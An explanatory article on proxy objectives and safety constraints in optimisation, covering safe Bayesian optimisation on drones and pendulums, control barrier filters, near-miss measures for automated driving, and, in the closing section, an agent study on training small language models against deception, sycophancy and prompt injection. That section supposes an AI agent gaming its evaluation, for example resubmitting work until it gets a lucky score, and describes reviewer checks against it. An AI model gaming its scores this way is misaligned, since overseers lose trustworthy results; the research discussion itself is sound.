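The 2016 experiments used a real Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, with overhead cameras tracking its position. In the first, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm tuned two gains over 30 trials. The only safety constraint was that a configuration must not score much worse than the initial one. The possible gains included values that would certainly have caused a crash, but the algorithm never tried a configuration below the safety threshold.

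The 2015 paper had argued for this kind of constraint because an unstable controller usually scores badly. That reasoning failed in the second experiment, where Berkenkamp and colleagues switched to a more sophisticated controller and a score that measured only how far the drone was from its target. The score was again the only constraint, and the algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, with a time constant as low as 0.3, compared with 0.9 at the start. These settings tracked the target quickly but amplified measurement noise, and the run ended in a serious crash.

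The first score also penalised speed, tilt, rotation and large commands, so a dangerously jerky controller scored badly on it. The second score left out these penalties, so the team added a separate constraint that the drone must not rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm then stopped short of the dangerous region and found configurations with more damping, which allowed slightly faster tracking within the limit.

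Separating the constraint from the score is useful because the search tries to raise the score as far as it can but only has to keep the constraint from falling too low. If one number is used for both, anything it leaves out is unprotected. The 0.5 limit is still a judgement. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe fast rotation as one indication of unsafe behaviour, and the sideways move was hard to perform with rotation below 0.4, so even good configurations came close to the limit.

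In further experiments the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre, first at 1 metre per second and then faster. The best settings at low speed became unsafe at high speed. The team treated speed as an additional input to the model, which let them safely raise it to 1.8 metres per second, where the best configuration only just satisfied the limit on tracking error. A configuration that meets its constraints in one set of conditions may therefore fail them in another, and a search for performance tends to push settings towards the limits of the constraints.

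### The smoothness bound

The proof requires a particular value of $\beta$, the number of standard deviations in the safety margin:

$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma_0\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ describes the measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ is the most information the measurements so far could have provided about the function. The problem is $B$, which must be at least as large as the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a collection of functions built from the chosen kernel. Broadly, the RKHS norm is larger for functions that rise and fall more abruptly than the kernel implies.

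If a function takes the values $y$ at a few configurations, and $K$ is the matrix of correlations between them, its norm is at least $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y}$. Suppose two neighbouring configurations have a correlation of 0.9. If the function equals 1 at both, its norm can be as low as 1.03. If it falls from 1 to −1 between them, its norm is at least 4.47. An engineer who has tested only the first configuration doesn't know which case applies. Measurements give a lower bound on the norm, but by themselves they can't rule out a sudden drop somewhere else.

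The quadrotor experiments avoided the problem by setting $\beta$ to 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole search. If the model is exactly right, a configuration at the edge of the allowed set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, so thirty independent trials there would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Most real trials lie further inside, so the actual risk is lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees a limit.

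Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a heuristic of this kind, often a constant $\beta$ of 2, 3 or 4. To see whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run, and counted a violation whenever a run tried a configuration whose value was below the safety threshold.

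| Safety margin | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too cautious) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

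Final performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the algorithm achieved. The last three versions had a target failure probability of at most 1% and used a newer formula for $\beta$, which is less conservative than the one above and easier to calculate from the data.

In the second row, where the bound was set too low, fewer than 1% of runs overall included a violation, but for the worst function more than one run in eight did. The average is misleading because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer has only one machine, which may resemble the worst function.

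A very cautious bound isn't a good solution either, because it can stop the search from exploring. In the earlier example with one measurement of 1.5, a $\beta$ of 2 allowed configurations whose correlation with the measured one was 0.80 or more. If $B$ is 10, $\beta$ is at least 10, and the correlation has to be at least 0.989. If no other candidate meets that threshold, the algorithm can't try anything new. This happened in almost a third of runs even when Fiedler and colleagues supplied the correct norm.

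These percentages don't predict how often real machines will fail, because all the functions were synthetic and a controller's true performance may change more gently. The quadrotor team had also chosen cautious kernel settings, which proved conservative for the real drone in the second experiment. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that constant margins have worked in practice, but they object that a heuristic which needs adjusting by trial and error defeats the purpose if the first violation could destroy the machine. Where a crash means only a failed run, they recommend other algorithms that explore more boldly and accept a few crashes.

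### Replacing the norm with a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO, which needs two different numbers. $L$ is the greatest rate at which the constraint can change between configurations (a Lipschitz bound), and $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. If a trial at $c$ gives the reading $y$, then for any other configuration $c'$

$$g(c') \geq g(c) - L\,|c-c'| \geq y - E - L\,|c-c'|$$

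The algorithm allows $c'$ only if the right-hand side is at least zero. With a reading of 0.8, a maximum error of 0.1 and a maximum slope of 5, it can move by at most $(0.8-0.1)/5 = 0.14$. If both limits are correct, it is certain that no trial will violate the constraint. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which allowed configuration to try, but a poor model can then only slow the search.

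In the same tests, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and achieved a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt. There is no proof that it will always explore well. The test also gave it information that an engineer would not have, because the researchers calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%. (The versions of SafeOpt received the same slope limit.)

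*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a short follow-up on controller tuning, suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. This is more practical than guessing an abstract norm, but any error in the simulation becomes an error in the guarantee. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) objects that estimating the slope is about as hard as estimating the norm.

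They mention a simple system that shows why. At each time step, the machine's deviation from its target is multiplied by a number $a$ that depends on the tuning. The deviation shrinks if $a$ is below 1 and grows if $a$ is above 1. A deviation that starts at 1 equals $a^{350}$ after 350 steps, the number of readings in one of the quadrotor's five-second trials. The slope of this function is about 0.3 at $a = 0.98$, 350 at $a = 1$ and 351,000 at $a = 1.02$. An engineer who measured the slope in the stable region would therefore set $L$ far too low, while an $L$ large enough to hold everywhere would leave almost no room to change the tuning.

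### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach is to keep SafeOpt and estimate the norm during the search. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts with a neural network's estimate and checks it against thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements so far. The estimate must exceed the average norm of these functions by a statistical safety margin. If it still doesn't after the algorithm has generated more functions, the algorithm multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. In toy examples with a true norm of 1, the required bound was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

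The method assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially when the true function changes abruptly and there are few measurements. Every search starts with few measurements, so the estimate is least reliable at the start. Under this assumption, the 2024 paper proves that the norm estimate is high enough with a stated probability, but it leaves a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

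The 2025 method supplies that proof. It generates 1,000 random functions, ranks them by norm, discards just under 80 of the largest, and uses the next largest norm as the bound (or a higher value if the neural network or an earlier round gave one). This works if the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as theirs. With the settings used in the experiments, the proof gives 99% confidence that the whole search stays safe with a probability of at least $0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.89$. About one search in nine could therefore include a safety violation without contradicting the guarantee.

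Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their assumption. A real machine has one fixed response to its settings, and their random generator did not produce it. The assumption replaces a guess about one number with a guess about what kinds of function are likely. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, but those functions were also random sums of kernels, so they probably resembled the ones the method generates.

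The evidence from machines is encouraging but limited. In six simulated control tasks, the 2025 method improved performance without violations. Ordinary SafeOpt frequently violated the constraint when given a small norm, crashing a lunar lander in one task, and mostly explored too little when given a large one. Both papers also tested their methods on a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm with a hinged rod that the controller must keep upright. Neither reported a failure, in 15 measurements with the 2024 method and 30 rounds with the 2025 method. If the trials were independent, these results would be compatible with failure rates of up to 18% and 10% per trial, respectively.

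The 2025 paper also defines safety as a minimum reward, which led to the quadrotor's crash. It lists separating the constraints from the reward as future work. The 2024 pendulum experiment had a separate constraint on the rod's angle.

### When every constraint holds and the machine still does harm

Better estimates of the norm or the slope make the machine more likely to satisfy its constraints, but they can't show that the constraints are the right ones. The 2024 paper gives distance to obstacles as a typical constraint, and a hypothetical example with a warehouse robot shows what that constraint can miss.

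Suppose engineers tune the robot's cruising speed on a test course, with delivery time as the score. The robot must stay at least 0.40 metres from the shelves and within 5 centimetres of its planned path. It takes 0.3 seconds to react to an unexpected obstacle and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so at speed $v$ its stopping distance is

$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2}$$

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
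|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Closest approach to a shelf (limit 0.40 m) | 0.50 m | 0.42 m |
| Largest departure from the path (limit 5 cm) | 1 cm | 4 cm |
| Stopping distance | 0.55 m | 1.60 m |
| A person steps out 1.2 m ahead | Stops 0.65 m away | Hits the person at about 1.3 m/s |

The algorithm's safety guarantee held, since no trial came too close to a shelf or strayed too far from the path. The guarantee would also have held with perfect knowledge of the norm and no measurement noise. But nobody stepped out in front of the robot on the test course, so stopping distance affected neither the score nor the constraints. The search therefore accepted longer stopping distances in exchange for speed, just as an optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices any quality that its score omits.

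Engineers can fix this case by requiring the robot to be able to stop within the distance it can see. The quadrotor team's limit on rotation was a similar fix, but the team learned from a crash that it needed one. Near-miss measures such as time-to-collision cover a wider range of dangerous encounters with a single constraint, though they are proxies too.

Checking a safety constraint in simulation adds another source of error. Suppose the simulation assumes that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but the real robot's worn brakes slow it at only 1.5. From a speed of 2 metres per second, the real robot would stop in 1.93 metres instead of 1.60. If it had been tuned to stop within 1.7 metres, it would pass every simulated trial but exceed that limit on the warehouse floor.

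### Tuning the filter that overrides unsafe commands

Instead of relying on the controller's settings alone, engineers can put a filter between the controller and the motors. A control barrier function is a common way to build one. It is a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$, such as its position and speed, that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter permits a command $u$ only if

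$$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. If the controller's command breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't. The closer the machine gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. Under this rule $h$ can at worst shrink like $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never falls below zero, provided that the model of the machine is right and a permitted command always exists.

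The setting $\alpha$ is an obvious one to tune. For example, a robot might drive straight towards a wall and have to stay 0.3 metres away. If $d$ is its distance from the wall and $v$ its speed, then $h = d - 0.3$ and the rule becomes $v \leq \alpha(d-0.3)$. A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot brake later and finish sooner. The table below compares a simulated robot that can change speed instantly with a robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared.

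| $\alpha$ (per second) | Braking starts at | Closest approach in the simulation | Closest approach with limited brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 1.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| 2.5 | 1.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.1 m |
| 4 | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | Hits the wall at 0.9 m/s |

In the simulation, the constraint holds for every $\alpha$, so a search for the shortest travel time picks the largest available value. The filter's mathematics is correct, but its model omits the braking limit.

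Running SafeOpt or LoSBO on the real robot would reveal the limit, because the trials would measure the actual distance to the wall. However, trials up to $\alpha = 2$ would not show that the distance is about to fall. The closest approach stays at about 0.3 metres until then, and beyond that it falls by up to 0.5 metres per unit of $\alpha$. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from the wall, the measurement error is at most 0.02 metres, and the robot has just passed a trial at $\alpha = 2$. With the correct slope limit of 0.5, LoSBO can go no further than 2.16, which is safe. An engineer who has seen only the flat part might consider a slope limit of 0.1 generous. LoSBO could then jump to 2.8, where the robot stops about 1.4 centimetres from the wall.

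Further problems can arise if the controller is learned. Engineers who want the filter to intervene rarely may include the number of interventions in the score. A search can reduce that number by making the controller more careful, but it can also do so by raising $\alpha$, which weakens the filter so that it intervenes less often. A controller trained with the filter switched on may also learn to drive at full speed towards obstacles and rely on the filter to brake. The combined system then passes its tests but has no protection if the filter fails.

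The filter can also be learned, for instance when a neural network estimates $h$ from camera images. If the network overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.4 metres, the robot will hit the wall even with perfect brakes, because the error is larger than the 0.3-metre margin. Subtracting the largest possible error from the estimate would restore the guarantee, but engineers would have to know that error for every situation the robot might enter, including those that only a newly tuned controller would reach.

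Selection makes such errors more likely in the final system. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the network and keeps the one that gives the shortest travel time without a collision on the test course. Versions that overestimate distances let the robot brake later, so it finishes sooner. With $\alpha = 2$, an overestimate of 10 centimetres raises the permitted speed by 0.2 metres per second at every distance. The search would therefore favour networks that dangerously overestimate distances, as long as the error is too small to cause a collision during the test.

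These figures for filters come from a simplified model, not an experiment. The quadrotor and pendulum studies tuned controllers, so they don't show how often a search on real hardware would weaken a filter in this way. To find out, a team could tune $\alpha$ in simulation and on the machine, then compare the measured stopping distances in front of a soft obstacle, at speeds and on floors that the search didn't use.

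## How well do near-miss measures stand in for crashes?

Crashes are too rare to serve as the score when engineers tune a self-driving car. By the rule of three, showing that a configuration causes fewer than one serious crash per million kilometres would take about three million kilometres without one, or almost seven years of non-stop driving at 50 km/h. SafeOpt and similar algorithms don't solve this, because they can only enforce constraints that an ordinary trial can measure.

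Engineers therefore measure near misses. General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts in 1968 as a supplement to accident records, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a 2022 review by Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues. Developers of automated vehicles now use near-miss measures as objectives for planners (the software that chooses a car's path and speed), as warning signals during a drive, and as filters for finding dangerous moments in recorded traffic.

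### Three common measures

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and course. For a car at distance $d$ behind another, with closing speed $w$ (the follower's speed minus the leader's),

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{w} \ \text{ if } w > 0, \qquad \text{TTC} = \infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Required deceleration is how hard the follower must brake to avoid a crash if the leader keeps its speed. Braking at a rate $a$ removes the closing speed over a distance of $w^2/2a$, which must be no more than $d$, so

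$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{w^2}{2d}$$

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where two paths cross. If one road user leaves the shared area at time $t_1$ and the other enters it at $t_2$, then

$$\text{PET} = t_2 - t_1$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 25 metres behind one travelling at 15 m/s, has a TTC of 5 seconds and a required deceleration of 0.5 m/s². If a pedestrian steps off a crossing 0.8 seconds before a car drives onto it, the PET is 0.8 seconds.

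### A dangerous gap with a perfect score

Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 5 metres, both travelling at 30 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard half a second later. During that half second, the leader slows by 4 m/s and the gap shrinks by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ metre. After that both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower closes the remaining 4 metres at a steady 4 m/s.

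| Time since the leader braked | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m | 0 m/s | Infinite | 0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 4 m | 4 m/s | 1.0 s | 2 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 2 m | 4 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 0 m | 4 m/s | Collision | Collision |

The required deceleration is misleading even after the leader brakes, because the formula assumes the leader's speed is constant. At half a second it gives 2 m/s², but the leader is slowing at 8 m/s², so the follower would need 10 m/s², which is about the limit for good tyres on a dry road.

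A tuner that maximises the minimum time to collision (TTC) would not penalise a 5-metre following gap if the leader held its speed in every test. Speeds vary a little in real traffic, but a follower closing that gap at 0.5 m/s still has a TTC of 10 seconds, which seems too long to count as a near miss. If the score also penalises braking for cars that cut in, the short gap may score better than a longer one.

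With a reaction time of half a second and equal brakes, the follower needs a gap of at least $30 \times 0.5 = 15$ metres. Time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed, would show the problem, since it is only 0.17 seconds here. But headway does not account for closing speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a 40-metre gap has a headway of 2 seconds whether the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s or 5 m/s.

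TTC also works poorly at junctions. Westhofen and colleagues point out that if the calculation treats cars as points, it predicts a collision only when both points reach the same place at the same moment. Two cars, each 4.5 metres long and travelling at 10 m/s, will collide if their centres are due to cross the same spot 0.3 seconds apart, because each car takes 0.45 seconds to clear it. The TTC is still infinite, because the points never meet. Using the cars' real dimensions helps, and Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several measures at urban junctions.

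Rules based on these measures can also label training data. In *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) had language models write 300,000 driving scenarios and ran them in a simulator. They calculated measures such as minimum TTC and headway distance, then used rules to label each outcome, for example as unsafe or inefficient. If the rules miss a danger, a system trained on the labels may learn to treat it as safe.

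### Tuning a planner and searching for tests

Engineers tune a planner by searching for settings that score well on near-miss measures. They also use these measures to find test scenarios, keeping the planner fixed and searching for traffic situations in which it scores badly.

A poor measure is usually more dangerous in tuning than in scenario search, because tuning can settle on settings, such as the 5-metre gap, whose risks the measure misses. In scenario search, the team can run each suspicious situation and see whether the car crashes, so a false alarm wastes only simulation time. Missing a dangerous situation is worse, especially if the team then treats the small number of flagged cases as evidence of safety.

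A scenario search can also find crashes that no planner could avoid. If another car cuts in 5 metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the TTC is 0.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 10 m/s². A search for low TTC readily produces such cases. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this false rejection, because the car fails a test it physically cannot pass. Tuning a planner on these scenarios could make it needlessly cautious in ordinary traffic.

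Tests that are too easy let unsafe cars pass. For instance, if a car can go through a green light without changing speed, the test can't distinguish careful driving from reckless driving. Li and colleagues also question whether a car that passes a difficult test will pass easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots for this property and for a related kind of consistency, and most fell short. A team therefore can't safely test only the scenarios with the worst near-miss scores and assume the car will handle the rest.

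### Which near misses lead to crashes?

A more elaborate measure can make a scenario search much more efficient. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025) searched simulated drives that ended without a crash for moments that nearly went wrong. They took about ten seconds around each moment and ran four versions with a nearby vehicle's model or steering changed.

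They compared two ways of choosing the moments. The proximity method took other road users who came within a set distance, in order of appearance. The risk-based method also predicted whether their paths would cross the car's path, or come close to it if the car's speed and turning changed slightly. The table shows the results for two driving systems, with up to four moments per drive.

| Driving system | Method | Moments tested | Collisions | Collisions per moment |
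|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Proximity | 335 | 30 | 0.09 |
| InterFuser | Risk-based | 274 | 93 | 0.34 |
| Transfuser | Proximity | 384 | 34 | 0.09 |
| Transfuser | Risk-based | 179 | 28 | 0.16 |

The risk-based method was clearly better for InterFuser. For Transfuser, it was more efficient, but the proximity method found more collisions in total because it tested more than twice as many moments. The proximity method might have been more competitive if it had ordered the encounters by how close they came instead of when they happened.

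Naziri and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict crashes from an encounter's minimum TTC, distance and relative speed. In most scenarios it identified 64% to 86% of the encounters that led to crashes, but only 12% to 41% of its warnings were correct. The measurements came from the original drive, and the crashes happened after the researchers altered it. Some crashes came from encounters with a TTC above 30 seconds, which means that a small change in another driver's behaviour can turn an apparently safe encounter into a crash. The high TTC wasn't necessarily wrong for the original drive.

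### From simulation to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether dangerous simulations predict dangerous behaviour by a real car. They simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of runs.

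The team then repeated seven of the cases on a track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations were unsafe, and fourteen of the fifteen based on safe or marginally safe simulations were safe. If the runs were independent, agreement at least this strong between simulation and track would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The simulator was useful for choosing tests, but its predictions for individual runs were imprecise. In one case, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. In another, it varied between 3.4 and 14.4 metres over five track runs. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulation wasn't accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

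One run ended in a collision with the dummy. These are its near-miss measurements beside those of three runs without a collision:

| Result in simulation | Minimum distance on track | Minimum TTC on track | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.06 m | 2.10 s | Yes |
| Unsafe | 1.58 m | 1.20 s | No |
| Marginally safe | 1.94 m | 0.75 s | No |
| Safe | 2.79 m | 1.32 s | No |

The minimum distance was positive because Fremont and colleagues measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper. A pedestrian beside the car can be closer to the centre without being hit, because the sides are only 0.95 metres from it. The team planned to measure from the car's surface in future.

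TTC was even less informative, since six runs without a collision had a lower minimum TTC than the run with one. The car had braked and then repeatedly inched forward. The team divided distance by relative speed to get TTC, so if it used the same centre-based distance, a car creeping at 1 m/s would have a TTC of about 2.1 seconds when its bumper touched the dummy. A tuner using minimum TTC would rank the collision as safer than the six runs without one.

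### High benchmark scores and poor driving

Planners also have to cope with the results of their own mistakes, which many benchmarks don't test. An open-loop test scores a plan against recorded traffic, but the car doesn't continue from where the plan leads. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its errors change the situations it faces next.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that open-loop and closed-loop scores were negatively correlated on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real traffic. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches what a human driver did over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort, among other things. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

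| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based planner, acceleration limit 1.0 m/s² | 38 | 77 |
| The same planner, acceleration limit 0.1 m/s² | 48 | 54 |
| Learned planner (PDM-Open) | 86 | 54 |
| Improved rule-based planner (PDM-Closed) | 42 | 92 |

The first two rows are in effect a very small parameter search. A tuner that chose between the two acceleration limits by open-loop score would pick the one that leads to much worse driving.

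Dauner and colleagues then combined the two PDM planners, and an early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition. The hybrid takes the first two seconds of a plan from the rule-based planner and lets a learned model adjust the rest. The simulator steers using only those first two seconds, so the adjustments doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without improving the driving, and the closed-loop score stayed at 92.

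Closed-loop scores are proxies too. PDM-Closed chooses between candidate plans using a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, so it directly optimises the benchmark's definition of good driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) adds that the simulated traffic follows a model similar to the simple rule-based planner, which may give that planner an unfair advantage.

### Do safety-based scores solve the problem?

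Matching a human driver's path isn't a near-miss measure, so the nuPlan result doesn't show that safety scores fail in the same way. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores the safety and progress of a four-second plan. Its formula is

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures avoidance of at-fault collisions, DAC measures staying on the drivable area, C measures comfort and EP measures progress. TTC here is a score between 0 and 1, not a time. In the original experiments, this formula agreed better with closed-loop results than the older open-loop score.

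*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the published NAVSIM scores of eight planners with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The rank correlation with the closed-loop results was 0.90 for the total NAVSIM score, 0.83 for progress, 0.59 for time to collision (TTC) and 0.45 for collision avoidance. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores for collisions, drivable area and TTC, but came fifth in closed loop.

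The low correlations for TTC and collisions are weak evidence. With only eight planners, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, and removing SafeDrive raises their correlation with closed-loop results to about 0.67. The Bench2Drive score also mixes safety with route completion, so a planner can rank lower without crashing more.

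Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop in rank to penalties for slow driving. However, the Bench2Drive protocol they used reports slowness separately. SafeDrive also scored higher for progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that beat it in closed loop. The cause of the drop is therefore unclear.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *LaWanle*, a study of whether planners can make ordinary turns at junctions. Four planners with NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's succeeded on 86% to 95% of its turn samples. In three closed-loop simulators, the same planners passed only 9% to 68% of turns, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient. Across the wider set of planners, most failures involved no other vehicle, and often the car left the road.

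NAVSIM misses this because its test positions all lie on or near the path of a human driver, so a planner that turns slightly too little never has to recover from the error. In closed loop, rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction made three planners fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they had otherwise passed. When the researchers corrected the heading of each plan during failed turns, about half succeeded.

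A newer version of NAVSIM is meant to address this. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second round of plans from positions the car might have reached, using images prepared in advance. This brings the test closer to real driving, but the four planners in the turning study still scored between 88.6 and 91.7 out of 100 on it.

Switching to closed-loop tests doesn't remove the effect of selection. In the turning study, five planners had a "home" simulator, which their developers had used to train them or report results. On average, they passed 64% of turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. Two of the planners weren't trained on scenes from their home simulator, but their developers may have chosen the final versions by their scores on it.

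*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a related study of driving in the AlpaSim simulator, shows how this affects rankings. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from its route.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Scenes with a score of zero, out of 433 |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 63 |

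The planner with the lowest NAVSIM score had by far the fewest zeros, probably because its developers had trained it in AlpaSim. The other three ranked in the same order on both tests. NAVSIM may therefore help compare planners trained in similar ways, but even the planner with the highest NAVSIM score failed half the scenes.

In one case from the same study, near-miss scores rewarded the wrong behaviour. The researchers ran openpilot, a driver-assistance model not designed for turning at junctions, in a second simulator. It had the best collision and TTC scores of the seven planners but completed only 22% of its routes because it often stalled. A search that maximised only those two scores would choose openpilot.

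A benchmark can also understate the value of a useful change. When *DriveMind* (2026) added a component that tracks several hypotheses over time, its NAVSIM score rose only from 78.2 to 81.0, but its Bench2Drive score improved substantially more. A team that tuned on NAVSIM might reject such a component if it made the software slower. Developers also build the NAVSIM score into planners, as in *CLOVER* (2026), which uses it to judge possible trajectories.

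### The case for near-miss measures

Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than crashes. Suppose a planner has 4 crashes and 400 near misses over a long test. The random error is about 50% for the crash count and 5% for the near-miss count. If another planner reduced both by a fifth, the change would be easy to detect in near misses but almost impossible to detect in crashes.

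Experimental results are also encouraging for scenario search. Naziri and colleagues' risk-based method found 14.6 InterFuser collisions per hour of simulation, compared with 3.5 when they tested every second of each drive. Open-loop scores can be informative too. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on varied real-world scenes and found some agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. The same planner was worst on both.

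For tuning, near misses must also predict crashes after the planner changes. Let $N$ be the number of near misses and $q$ the share of dangerous encounters that end in a crash, so that

$$\text{expected crashes} = N \times q$$

If $q$, the ratio of crashes to near misses, is the same for every configuration, fewer near misses mean fewer crashes. But tuning can change $q$. A planner with 400 near misses and a $q$ of 1% would have 4 crashes, while one with 200 near misses and a $q$ of 4% would have 8. The search could raise $q$ this way by removing mild encounters, such as late but gentle braking, while shortening the distance to the car ahead.

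Westhofen and colleagues note that researchers have long discussed how reliable and valid near-miss measures are for human traffic. Crash records can help test such a measure, for example by showing whether junctions with more near misses also have more crashes. However, busy junctions may have more of both just because more cars pass through them, so studies need to account for traffic volume. Even then, a correlation across junctions doesn't establish that tuning a planner to have fewer near misses will prevent crashes. Establishing that requires comparing several tuned versions of the same planner, with enough driving or realistic simulation to estimate $q$ for each.

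## What changes when the optimiser is an AI agent?

In the driving examples, the tuner could change only parameters an engineer had listed, such as an acceleration limit. An AI agent can read the research behind its score, write a training method that nobody had listed, and try to influence the evaluation, for instance by resubmitting the same work until it gets a lucky result.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents trained small open language models to reduce ten "alignment failures". These are unwanted behaviours such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the text being processed). Each configuration was a complete training method, including the training objective, data and settings.

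In one side experiment on sycophancy, agents did better when they had more freedom to write new methods. Agents restricted to standard fine-tuning could build almost any training data, but they closed at most 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Agents that could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents without these restrictions closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. An engineer who had given a conventional tuner a menu of data settings would probably have missed most of the improvement.

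The agents rarely invented methods from scratch. They started from a literature survey and could search the web. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### How the search worked

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and posted them to a shared forum. The target models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

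Three to five benchmarks defined the score for each failure. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$, which is zero if any benchmark stays at or below its baseline. The geometric mean also penalises uneven gains. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score of 26.4% implies only about 8% on the third. The ordinary average of the three would have been about 36%.

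The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising, so the researchers added several safeguards:

- **Capability checks.** The evaluator rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results in general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) or following precise instructions (IFEval).
- **Code review.** Before each training run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
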